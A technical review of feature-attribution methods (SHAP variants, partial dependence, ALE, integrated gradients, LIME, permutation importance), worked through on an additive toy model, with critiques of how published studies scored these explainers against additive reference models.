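The example model is f = 2x_1 + x_2², where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The row to explain is (1, 2), where the model predicts 2 + 4 = 6. The average prediction is 1, because 2x_1 averages 0 and x_2² averages 1. The centred curves are therefore 2x_1 and x_2² − 1. At this row they equal 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the difference between the prediction and the average.

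The example has no link function. For a model that has one, the same algebra holds on the scale of the additive predictor.

### Partial dependence and ALE

When partial dependence sets feature j to a value z in every row of an additive model, the other features contribute the same average whatever z is, so the result is

PD_j(z) = f_j(z) + constant

In the example, the two curves are 2x_1 + 1 and x_2². At the row (1, 2), their values are 3 and 4, which add up to 7, but the model predicts 6. One has to centre the curves before adding them or comparing their heights.

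The curve's shape is exact even if the average covers only one row, because the constant cancels from every difference along the curve. The invented rows don't distort the shape either. If ρ is 0.9, a row with x_1 = 3 and x_2 = −3 almost never occurs, but the formula gives x_1 the same effect there as in any other row.

ALE averages slopes instead of predictions:

ALE_j(z) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | X_j = t] dt − constant

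ALE's integral runs from the bottom of the feature's range up to z, and the constant centres the curve. In an additive model, the slope ∂f/∂x_j is f_j′(t) in every row, so averaging over rows leaves it unchanged and integrating it recovers f_j. Software replaces the slope with a difference across a narrow bin. In the example model, moving x_1 from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the prediction from 1.0 + x_2² to 1.2 + x_2², a difference of 0.2 for any value of x_2. Apley uses the similar function x_1 + x_2² to show how these paired differences remove the influence of a correlated feature. ALE returns 2x_1 and x_2² − 1, so its values at the example row are 2 and 3.

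ALE is also much faster to compute. It needs two predictions per row, while partial dependence needs one per row for every value on the curve. For a boosted tree model of the incomes of 30,162 people, Apley's ALE curves took about 9 seconds each and the partial dependence curves about 9 minutes. The two sets of curves were nearly identical.

A third kind of curve, the marginal plot, looks similar but fails on correlated features. It shows the average prediction among rows that actually have the value z. With ρ = 0.5, its curve for x_2 is x_2² + x_2, because rows with a high x_2 also tend to have a high x_1. This puts the curve's lowest point at −0.5 instead of at 0, where the model's own parabola has its minimum. Apley compares this error to leaving a correlated variable out of a regression.

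### Two versions of SHAP

SHAP needs a rule for predicting when only some feature values are known. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the values of the features in the set S are known. SHAP then gives feature j the attribution

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j, and p is the number of features. The weights average the changes over all orders in which the values could become known, and game theorists call the result the Shapley value.

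The two main versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the unknown values:

- **Interventional SHAP** draws them from the whole dataset, without regard to the values already known.
- **Conditional SHAP** draws them only from cases that share the known values.

Other names for these are marginal and observational SHAP. (Confusingly, marginal SHAP does not condition on the known values, but Apley's marginal plot does.)

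For the row (1, 2), the averages are:

| Known values | v, interventional | v, conditional | v, conditional with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_1 = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x_2 = 2 | 4 | 4 + 4ρ | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The versions differ only in the row for x_2 = 2. Among cases with x_2 = 2, the average of x_1 is 2ρ, so the average of 2x_1 is 4ρ instead of 0. (Knowing x_1 also changes what to expect of x_2² in general, but at x_1 = 1 the expected value happens to stay at 1.)

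In the interventional version, x_1 adds 2 whether it becomes known first (3 − 1) or second (6 − 4), and x_2 adds 3 either way, so the attributions are 2 and 3. In the conditional version with ρ = 0.5, x_1 adds 2 if it comes first but nothing if it comes second, because its expected contribution given x_2 already equals its actual contribution. Its attribution is the average, 1. x_2 adds 5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its attribution is 4. For any ρ, the conditional attributions at this row are 2 − 2ρ and 3 + 2ρ.

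The interventional result holds for every additive model. When x_j becomes known, the prediction changes by f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j, whatever else is known, so

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

This is the simplest case of a theorem by Bordt and von Luxburg. They proved that interventional Shapley values recover the curves of any model without interactions, however strongly the features depend on each other. For conditional Shapley values, they proved this only for independent features, and they give a counterexample with correlated ones. A model with interactions between up to n features needs an explanation with terms for groups of up to n features. The theorem covers exact Shapley values, on a scale where the model is additive. They also tested KernelSHAP, the standard SHAP program for arbitrary models, on an additive model of commuting data, and its attributions lay almost exactly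 on the one curve they plotted.

No curve in x_1 alone could match the conditional attributions. With ρ = 0.5, the attribution of x_1 is 1 at the row (1, 2) but 3 at (1, −2), although x_1 is the same in both. They differ because conditional SHAP follows the four-step averaging recipe for functional ANOVA, which creates interactions when features correlate, and then splits each interaction equally. At (1, 2), the recipe gives main effects of 2 and 5 and an interaction of −2. Adding half of the interaction to each main effect gives attributions of 1 and 4.

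### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose the table has a third standard normal feature, x_3, that boosting never selected. It has a correlation of 0.5 with x_1, and x_2 is now independent of both. In a row with x_1 = 1, x_2 = 2 and x_3 = 1, interventional SHAP gives attributions of 2, 3 and 0, while conditional SHAP gives 1.5, 3 and 0.5. The conditional attribution for x_3 is 0.5 because x_3 becomes known before x_1 in half of the feature orders, where it raises the expected value of 2x_1 from 0 to 1, and it adds nothing in the rest.

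*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the general formula for a linear model with two features. An unused feature with value x gets ρβx/2, where β is the coefficient of the feature the model uses. This is consistent with the game-theory rule that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing, because the rule applies to v, and the unused feature changes v.

Chen and colleagues show the effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The data also included body mass index, but the model did not use it. Interventional SHAP assigned body mass index an attribution of zero, while conditional SHAP assigned it a nonzero attribution, and the other features' attributions became relatively smaller.

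A test that treats any nonzero attribution to an unused feature as an error would therefore fail conditional SHAP on almost any table with correlated features, even if the values were computed exactly.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional averages, and assumed independence between features to make those averages easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the averages computed under this assumption, which were meant as an approximation, are the right definition.

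Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument. The numbers typed into a house-pricing program cause its output, whatever causes what in the housing market. To find out what one input does, we change it and leave the others alone. Houses with a large floor area tend to have large gardens, but typing in a larger floor area doesn't change the number in the garden field. Filling in the unknown values without conditioning on the known ones mimics such a change. They also give an extreme example, in which the model is f = x_1 and a second feature always equals the first. Conditional SHAP gives the second feature half of the credit, although the model doesn't use it. Janzing and colleagues warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

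Rozenfeld adds that conditional SHAP amounts to assuming causal links between the features in both directions and averaging the results. In the example with ρ = 0.5, treating x_1 as the cause of x_2 gives attributions of 2 and 3, and treating x_2 as the cause of x_1 gives 0 and 5. The conditional SHAP attributions are the averages, 1 and 4. Rozenfeld concludes that the method is fundamentally flawed. That follows if the attributions are read as causal effects, but they can also describe information, since someone who doesn't know x_1 can learn something about the prediction from the value of x_3.

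The best argument for conditional SHAP is that the interventional version evaluates the model on invented rows, some of which could never occur. Rozenfeld, who prefers the interventional version, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. A flexible model has no training data for such cases, so its predictions for them are arbitrary. The earlier models 2x_1, x_1 + x_2 and 2x_2 agree on every row that can occur if the two features are always equal. If both features average 0, then for a row where both equal 1, interventional SHAP gives attributions of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), while conditional SHAP gives (1, 1) for all three models. Someone who cares only about real cases could say that the interventional differences describe only the formula. Enouen and Liu favour the conditional version for much this reason, arguing that the interventional version puts too much emphasis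 on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure.

Credit for unused features can also be useful. A lender may remove a sensitive feature from a model that still relies on it through correlated features, and conditional SHAP can reveal this. Chen and colleagues make this point but add that an ordinary correlation analysis would also work.

They conclude that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP is right for every purpose. In the experiment with 40 causal genes, they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a related method that spreads coefficients over correlated features. Interventional SHAP then found more of the true genes than it had with the lasso, and did about as well as conditional SHAP had. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the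 model than the explanation method.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, in which a feature's attribution includes the effects it has by changing other features. This requires knowing which features cause which, and an additive model doesn't contain that information.

When the reference is a fitted boosted model, only the interventional definition matches it. A researcher can still test a conditional SHAP program, but the correct answer at the example row is then (1, 4). Computing that answer requires the joint distribution of the features as well as the curves, so the test works best with simulated features whose distribution is known.

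### Gradients and baselines

The gradient is the slope of the prediction in each feature. For an additive model it is f_j′(x_j), which here is 2 and 2x_2, or 2 and 4 at the example row. The slope doesn't measure a feature's contribution. At x_2 = 0 the gradient is 0 because the parabola is flat, but the centred curve equals −1 because x_2² is below its average there.

Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline row x′ to the row being explained:

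IG_j = (x_j − x_j′) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

In an additive model, the slope along feature j depends only on x_j, so the integral gives f_j(x_j) − f_j(x_j′). With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 2 and 4. They match the gradient only because 2x_2 and x_2² are both 4 at x_2 = 2. At x_2 = 3, the gradient would be 6 and integrated gradients would give 9. With a baseline of (1, 1), the attributions are 0 and 3.

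The model predicts 0 at the baseline (0, 0), the row of average feature values, but its average prediction is 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives x_2 an attribution of 4, while interventional SHAP gives it 3. The two methods agree if integrated gradients is averaged over many baselines drawn from the data. SHAP also gives x_2 an attribution of 4 if the user saves computing time by supplying a single row of feature averages as the background. Lundberg and Lee list this shortcut, but only under the assumption that the model is linear.

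*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) compared baselines for four attribution methods on five tabular datasets by replacing the highest-attributed features with noise and measuring how much the model's performance fell. Baselines drawn uniformly from each feature's range, or placed as far as possible from the row, often did little better than a random one, and no baseline was best everywhere. In an additive model, changing the baseline only shifts each feature's attributions by a constant, but this can change their ranking. For example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (−1, 1.5) changes the attributions from (2, 4) to (4, 1.75).

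Neither gradient method works on boosted stumps. A sum of stumps is a step function, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so both methods return zero effect. Testing gradient methods requires smooth base learners, such as splines.

### LIME with and without bins

The coefficients of LIME's linear model are local slopes only if the software uses the raw feature values. By default, the standard implementation first divides each feature into bins.

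Consider the version without bins. Suppose LIME draws its perturbed copies of the row from independent standard normal distributions and gives a copy at distance d from the row the weight exp(−d²/(2h²)), where h is the kernel width. The weighted values of x_2 then centre on 2/(1 + h²), and the best line through the parabola has a slope of

4/(1 + h²)

The coefficient of x_2 is close to the gradient, 4, when h is very small. It falls to 3.2 at h = 0.5, 2 at h = 1 and 0.8 at h = 2. The coefficient of x_1 is 2 at every width, because a line has the same slope everywhere. The kernel width therefore determines whether x_2 looks more or less important than x_1.

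Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that the program reports these slopes per standard deviation of the feature in the training data. In the example, one standard deviation is one unit, but with real house ages, getting an effect per year would require dividing the coefficient by the standard deviation.

The default version works quite differently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the steps:

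1. Split each feature at its quartiles into four bins.
2. For each copy, pick a bin at random for every feature, independently of the other features, and draw a value inside it.
3. Record for each feature whether the copy is in the same bin as the row being explained.
4. Fit a weighted linear model to these yes/no records. The more features differ in their bins, the less a copy counts.

They proved that the coefficients settle on an explicit formula as the number of copies grows, and that the explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of their explanations. For an additive model, the formula simplifies to

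LIME_j = (average of f_j in the row's own bin) − (average of f_j in the other bins)

In LIME, the kernel width cancels out. Correlation between features has no influence because LIME draws them independently, and a feature that the model never uses gets an attribution of zero.

In the example, both values are in the top quartile, which starts at 0.67. If the values LIME draws within each bin follow the distribution of the data, 2x_1 averages 2.54 in that bin and −0.85 across the others, which gives a coefficient of 3.39. For x_2², the averages are 1.86 and 0.71, which gives a coefficient of 1.14. Default LIME therefore ranks x_1 well ahead of x_2, while interventional SHAP ranks x_2 ahead of x_1 for the same row.

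Default LIME gives the same explanation to every row in the same bins. At the row (2, 1), interventional SHAP gives 4 and 0, but default LIME still gives 3.39 and 1.14. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning removes the obvious link between LIME and the gradient. A test that compares default LIME with the slopes of the curves therefore uses the wrong reference.

### Permutation importance

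Permutation importance describes a whole dataset instead of one prediction. It shuffles one column of the table and measures how much the model's error rises. For squared error, let e be the model's error before shuffling. In an additive model, shuffling replaces f_j(x_j) with the value of the same curve at a randomly chosen other row, and the expected rise in the mean squared error works out as

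2 · Var(f_j) + 2 · Cov(e, f_j)

where e is the outcome minus the prediction. If one measures the error against the model's own predictions, e is zero and only twice the variance of the curve remains. In the example, this gives 8 for x_1 and 4 for x_2, whatever their correlation.

With real outcomes, the covariance usually matters for boosted models because early stopping leaves part of each effect in the residuals. In the four-row example, the model after eleven steps was 2.06x_1, while the outcome followed 3x_1 + x_2. Twice the variance of the fitted curve is 8.5, but the importance measured against the outcomes is 12.4, which mixes the model truth with the data truth. Using the predictions as the outcomes checks an explainer against the model alone.

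Shuffling also creates combinations of values that never occur, which Rozenfeld notes is a problem for any permutation-based measure. With an additive model, this matters only if one objects to impossible rows in principle.

### Definition and estimation error

The formulas so far assume exact averages, but the programs estimate them from samples. Estimation error can therefore make an answer wrong even when the definition suits the purpose.

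KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, avoids computing v for all 2^p sets of features. It computes v for a sample of sets and fits a linear regression, in which the inputs record which features are known and the coefficients are the attributions. A set of s features gets the weight

(p − 1) / [C(p, s) · s · (p − s)]

where C(p, s) is the number of sets of that size. If the regression covers all sets, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

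On an additive model, far fewer sets are enough. The interventional v(S) is a sum with one term per feature, so the regression fits perfectly, and any sample that determines the coefficients gives the exact answer. The attributions must add up to a known total, which leaves p − 1 unknowns, so nine suitable sets are enough for ten features. With fewer sets, the regression has no unique solution, and the answer depends on how the program chooses among the possible solutions.

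This makes additive models an easy test of KernelSHAP's sampling, since KernelSHAP needs to sample many more sets for a model with interactions. Haug and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's explanations of a support vector machine got worse as the number of features rose, most of all on a dataset with 561 features. They attribute this to not sampling more sets to match the number of features.

The background rows are another source of error. Patel used 40, a realistic number because every extra row adds computing time. Over 40 random rows, the average of x_2² has a standard error of 0.22, so the attribution of x_2 would typically be between 2.8 and 3.2 instead of 3. Centring the reference curves over the same 40 rows removes this difference. Program settings can matter too. Patel switched off KernelSHAP's default feature selection, which can set attributions to exactly zero.

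Conditional SHAP is harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues tested the model x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 on simulated normal data. The estimates were exact immediately when the features were independent, but needed more samples as the correlations grew stronger. The feature distribution was known in this simulation. With real data it has to be estimated, which adds further error.

LIME has sampling noise even on many additive models. A straight line can't fit a parabola exactly, for example, so each new set of copies gives a slightly different line. When Patel explained a random forest repeatedly with different random seeds, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP.

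A larger sample is a simple way to tell the two kinds of discrepancy apart, because it reduces estimation error but not differences in definition. Default LIME, for example, will settle near 1.14 for x_2 however many copies it draws.

### Converting before comparing

The methods return very different numbers for the same model, even when each computes its own quantity without error. The table uses ρ = 0.5:

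| Method | x_1 and x_2 at the row (1, 2) | Correct value to compute from the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 3 and 4 | f_j(x_j) plus a constant, so centre both curves first |
| ALE | 2 and 3 | The centred curve |
| Interventional SHAP | 2 and 3 | f_j(x_j) minus its average over the background rows |
| Conditional SHAP | 1 and 4 | The Shapley formula with conditional averages of the curves |
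| Gradient | 2 and 4 | The slope of f_j at x_j |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2 and 4 | f_j(x_j) minus f_j at the baseline |
| LIME without bins, h = 1 | 2 and 2 | The slope of the weighted line through f_j |
| LIME with quartile bins | 3.39 and 1.14 | The average of f_j in the row's bin minus its average in the others |
| Permutation importance | 8 and 4 (whole dataset) | Twice the variance of f_j |

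The second premise holds only for partial dependence, ALE and interventional SHAP, and only after centring. The other methods should return a different quantity, which we can still compute from the curves.

It is safer to convert the reference into the explainer's terms than to convert the explainer's output into the reference's. A gradient, for example, can't generally be converted into a contribution, because the slope at one point doesn't determine the height of a curve. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's distance from its average gives the correct contribution for the line (2 × 1 = 2), but for the parabola it gives 4 × 2 = 8 instead of 3.

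Rescaling doesn't solve the problem either. To compare SHAP with LIME, Patel divided each attribution by the sum of the row's absolute attributions, which removes the difference in units. In the example, x_1's share would then be 40% under interventional SHAP and 75% under default LIME. The two methods still disagree because they measure different quantities. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist that would have studies report choices such as the baseline and how the method perturbs the data, along with the attributions.

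Much of what looks like failure on additive models is therefore a difference in definition. Scoring default LIME against the centred curves would give errors of 1.39 and 1.86 and a reversed feature ranking, even though LIME had computed its own quantity correctly. Such a score is little evidence of the program's quality, but it does show that people who read LIME's coefficients as contributions to the prediction would rank the wrong feature first.

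## Experiments that explain the additive model itself

No published experiment appears to fit a model by componentwise boosting, with mboost or a related package, and then score explainers against that model's curves. The evidence comes from similar models: spline models, additive neural networks, logistic regression, naive Bayes, an EBM and boosted stumps. Nearly all of it follows design A, and many of the poor scores are due to flaws in the comparison rather than in the explanation.

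### What the scores measure

These studies use four main scores.

- **Cosine distance** treats the true and the reported contributions as two arrows and equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It ignores the overall size of the contributions.
- **Euclidean distance** is the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows. It does register size, but it is in the units of the prediction, so nobody can compare a distance in dollars with one in log-odds.
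- **Kendall's tau** compares two rankings. It is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ignores how far apart the features are, so swapping two negligible features costs as much as swapping the top two.
- **Jaccard overlap** divides the number of features on both of two lists by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists that share six features have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The order within the lists doesn't count.

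Suppose a model's true contributions to a house price, in thousands, are +40 for floor area, −15 for age and +5 for the garden. Four wrong explanations would score as follows, with tau computed on absolute sizes, as is usual for importance rankings:

| Error in the explanation | Reported contributions | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything halved | 20, −7.5, 2.5 | 0 | 21.5 | 1 |
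| Sign of age flipped | 40, 15, 5 | 0.24 | 30 | 1 |
| Sizes of age and garden swapped | 40, −5, 15 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.33 |
| 300 added to everything | 340, 285, 305 | 0.53 | 520 | 0.33 |

The flipped sign would mislead a reader most, and tau does not detect it at all. The values in the last row have the right differences between houses but are all off by the same constant, which is what partial dependence returns if the average price is 300,000 and the curves are not centred.

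### Two thousand formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer ran the largest of these tests. They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of which were unused, and applied five explainers to them. The formulas themselves served as the models, so no model was trained on data. The features were independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Some formulas were sums of one-feature terms, while others also contained terms in two or three features.

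Joint terms can't be compared directly with the explanations, because the explainers return one number per feature. The MatchEffects algorithm therefore links a term of the model to a term of the explanation whenever they share a feature, and compares totals within each linked group. Suppose a model has one term for floor area, one for age, and one for age and garden together. The algorithm compares the floor area attribution on its own, but adds up the attributions for age and garden and compares the result with the sum of the model's other two terms. If those two terms total −15, attributions of −20 and +5 count as a perfect answer, and so do −5 and −10.

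If one term contained every feature, any explanation with the right total would score perfectly. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the groups match single features, on a scale where 1 means every comparison was one to one.

Errors grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, came closest to the truth on both distances. Whether LIME or MAPLE came closer depended on the distance used. MAPLE fits a local linear model with weights taken from a random forest. In an earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) say that whether direction or size matters more depends on the application.

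Each explainer's average covers a different set of formulas. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, partial dependence for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR (a program for conditional SHAP) for 40% and LIME for 39%. Some failures occurred because perturbed rows gave the formula invalid inputs, such as a negative number inside a logarithm, and others because the explainer ran out of memory or time. LIME appeared to improve as features were added only because the formulas it could still explain were simpler.

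Exact interventional SHAP values within a group always add up to the group's total minus its average. The study adds the average back before comparing, so exact values would score zero error however many interactions a group contained. The growing errors must therefore have come from estimation, for instance from sampling sets of features, or from numerical trouble in the formulas themselves. One plotted failure contains the term x_4/x_1, which grows without bound as x_1 approaches zero and has no finite average there.

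The same reasoning applies to SHAPR. Conditional and interventional SHAP are equivalent when features are independent, as they were here, so SHAPR's definition can't explain why it did much worse on interactions. The comparison is rough, though, because SHAPR produced explanations for fewer formulas.

### Spline models and additive networks on real data

For the second part of the study, Carmichael and Scheirer trained spline models and additive neural networks on three real tables: house prices in Boston, the Florida reoffending records, and FICO's data on home equity loans. Both kinds of model were sums of terms, mostly in one feature but some in several. The scores are average cosine distances:

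| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, splines | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending, splines | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| Reoffending, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Home loans, splines | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| Home loans, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |

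SHAP's near-zero errors are what Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem predicts, and they show that the standard program gets there in practice on correlated real data. This is the clearest positive result for any explainer in this literature. (On a small convolutional network for shrunken images of digits, whose terms each covered a few pixels, SHAP's error was 0.049, still the lowest of the five.)

The partial dependence column is much harder to believe. The matching score for the Boston models was 0.979, exactly the score of a thirteen-feature model with one term for each feature and a single pairwise term. On a model that close to additive, partial dependence should recover nearly every curve up to a constant. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) relies on the same correspondence. A feature that enters a model additively shows the same effect in its SHAP plot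 and its partial dependence plot, even if other features in the model interact. An error of 0.001 for one method and 0.340 for the other therefore can't reflect a real difference in the curves' shapes.

The appendix suggests that the difference arose because the partial dependence curves were not centred. For each feature, Carmichael and Scheirer computed partial dependence at 100 points, interpolated linearly between them and used the curve's value at the row's own feature value as the attribution. They describe no centring. For SHAP and SHAPR, they derive a correction that adds back the average of each true contribution, which puts both methods' attributions on the same level as the reference. Partial dependence would have needed a separate correction. In the house price example, perfect but uncentred curves had a cosine distance of 0.53, well within the range in the table.

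The published averages don't show how much of the error is due to height alone, but the plots suggest that height contributes, since some of the explained curves followed the true ones at a vertical offset. Carmichael and Scheirer note that such offsets change how the contributions rank. This is a fair objection to reading raw partial dependence values as contributions, but it isn't evidence that the method finds the wrong curves.

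LIME's scores have a related problem. The study ran LIME without bins and multiplied each local slope by the feature's value, which is correct for a straight line through the origin but not for most curves. For instance, if the predicted price stops rising with floor area above 200 square metres, floor area gets a contribution of 0 × 250 = 0 for a house of 250 square metres, although it may be adding 60,000 to the price.

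This might also explain why LIME did so much better on the networks than on the splines, if the networks learned straighter curves. The study trained both on the same tables with the same features in each term, so the shape of the curves is one of the few things that could differ.

Averages over rows can hide large errors on single features. One feature in the Boston data encodes the proportion of Black residents in each town. On the network's curve for this feature, SHAP's typical error was 0.13 times the interquartile range of the true contributions (the spread of their middle half), compared with 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. LIME captured only the feature's average contribution, and MAPLE missed the effect altogether. Even with the reservations about how the study scores LIME, an auditor who relied on LIME and MAPLE could have missed that the model was using race.

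### Logistic regression and naive Bayes

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) used simpler models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, on more datasets, 20 in all. Naive Bayes compares how typical each feature value is of one class and of the other, and treats the features as independent within a class. Its log-odds are therefore a sum of one-feature terms, as in logistic regression. The researchers gave the explainers the log-odds instead of the probabilities because both models are additive on the log-odds scale.

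They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and records the average change in the prediction. The main score was Spearman's rank correlation, computed on the absolute values of the attributions. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on order.

| Average rank correlation | LIME | KernelSHAP | Local permutation |
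|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The results varied widely by dataset. For logistic regression, KernelSHAP scored 0.90 on a dataset of banknote measurements and −0.30 on an insurance dataset. The top-ranked method also depended on the metric, since LIME came first on both cosine and Euclidean similarity.

The reference explains a large part of SHAP's apparently very poor results here, which contradict the near-zero errors above. For logistic regression, the reference is the coefficient times the feature's value, so Carmichael and Scheirer's objection to bare coefficients doesn't quite apply. However, the reference doesn't centre the value by subtracting the feature's mean. In the paper's own toy example, two 0/1 features both have a weight of 0.422. For a row with values 1 and 0, the reference contributions are 0.422 and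 0, so the second feature is treated as irrelevant. If each feature is 1 in half of the rows, interventional SHAP gives +0.211 and −0.211. SHAP ranks the features as equally important because the absence of the second lowers the prediction as much as the presence of the first raises it.

Local permutation importance shows how much this lowers the scores. In an additive model, replacing feature j with its values from all training rows changes the prediction on average by the mean of f_j minus f_j(x_j). That is the interventional SHAP value with the sign reversed, and the rank correlation ignores signs. Exact SHAP values with the training rows as the background would therefore get the scores in the right-hand column of the table, 0.55 and 0.63, and no correct centred explanation could have scored higher.

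Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised that local permutation beat SHAP and had no good explanation. The methods' definitions don't explain it, because the two agree in absolute size on these models. KernelSHAP must have run with a different background, or some of its settings must have interfered. One possible cause is its built-in feature selection, which Carmichael and Scheirer switched off because it would have filtered out far too many features.

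The paper leaves a second puzzle open. Rescaling the features before training changed the scores a lot for logistic regression and hardly at all for naive Bayes:

| Local permutation, average rank correlation | Mean 0, variance 1 | Median-based scaling | Scaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

An uncentred reference would produce this pattern. Moving a feature's zero point leaves the predictions of a logistic regression almost unchanged, but it shifts "coefficient times value" by a constant. When the features have mean 0, the reference for numerical columns is already centred, and the score is highest. A naive Bayes term compares two probability densities at the same value, and rescaling the feature changes both by the same factor, so the reference doesn't change. This explanation is incomplete, because KernelSHAP's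 scores for logistic regression followed a different pattern (0.40, 0.62 and 0.40 in the order of the table). But it means that much of the apparent sensitivity to preprocessing comes from the reference rather than the explainers.

The later paper *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) added linear regression. According to *Evaluating local explanations with MIAS*, a blog post summarising the paper, LIME and KernelSHAP explained linear regression faithfully but failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes. All three models are sums of one-feature terms on a suitable scale, so there is no reason for exact SHAP values to succeed on one and fail on the other two. I think the scale or the reference is more likely to be at fault than the explainers.

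### An EBM for heart attacks

The largest dataset in this group contains answers from 442,067 people to a US health survey. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used it to predict who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. Their main question was why published models of such data look so accurate. Two of the 39 features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, turned out to be largely consequences of heart disease. Removing them lowered the AUC of all ten models tested by about 0.05. An EBM with the remaining 37 features reached 0.843, the same as XGBoost and within 0.001 of the best model.

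The EBM also served as a reference for explainers. The researchers ranked the features by the EBM's own importances and compared this ranking with those from three explainers:

| Explainer and model | Samples | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP on the EBM | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP on the EBM | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME on the EBM | Any number tried | about 0.63 | 81% |
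| TreeSHAP on XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 | 94% |

TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for tree models. The last column is (1 + tau)/2, assuming no ties. LIME's top ten features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten, which means that about six of the ten were right, though Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half of the strongest features wrong.

The study concludes that KernelSHAP recovers the truth only gradually and needs hundreds of samples. A sample here most likely means a respondent whose prediction was explained, because importance is an average over people. If so, the result is weak evidence about KernelSHAP, because even the EBM's exact contributions would give an unreliable ranking from 25 people. For example, if one person in twenty has a condition, there is a 28% chance that none of 25 respondents has it, and the average size of its contribution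 would then be about half the true value. Averaging the exact contributions over the same respondents would separate KernelSHAP's error from the error due to sampling respondents, but the study doesn't report this check.

At 500 samples, the remaining gap could have several other sources. The EBM had pairwise terms, including ones that linked sex with age, general health and smoking. The number of pairs isn't given, but the library's default for 37 features would be about 33. SHAP divides each pairwise effect between its two features, while the EBM's software lists the importance of each pair separately.

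This can change a feature's rank. Suppose two independent features, x_1 and x_2, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model contains the terms 0.02x_1 and 0.10x_1x_2. The main effect of x_1 has an average size of 0.02, but its SHAP attribution is 0.02x_1 + 0.05x_1x_2, which has an average size of 0.05. In a SHAP ranking, x_1 would so move above any feature whose only effect had an average size of 0.03 or 0.04. If the main effect were 0.10x_1 instead, the average size would be 0.10 in both rankings. Pairwise terms therefore mostly reorder the weak features, which count as much as the strong ones in tau.

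The definition of importance also matters, as the example of the sea view, pool and garage showed, and so does the scale. The paper states neither the importance measure nor whether the explainers saw log-odds or probabilities. Readers can't tell from the published numbers how much of the gap comes from the pairs, the importance measure or the scale. Refitting the EBM without pairs and comparing average absolute contributions on the log-odds scale would remove all three differences.

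In the XGBoost row, TreeSHAP's explanation of a different model matched the EBM's ranking slightly better (tau 0.884) than KernelSHAP's explanation of the EBM itself (0.870). The EBM and the tree models made very similar predictions (correlation about 0.99), and TreeSHAP had twenty times as many samples. This comparison is design C, so it can't separate the effect of the explainer from that of the models. But it makes it less likely that KernelSHAP's 0.870 reflects a serious failure.

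More samples did not help LIME, which suggests that it was measuring something else. The setup also put LIME at a disadvantage because it received categories as whole numbers. Unless it was configured to handle them as categories, it would have treated the respondent's state, for example, as a quantity that rises from the first state on the list to the last, and a slope or set of bins along that scale would have little meaning.

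### Interactions in models that have none

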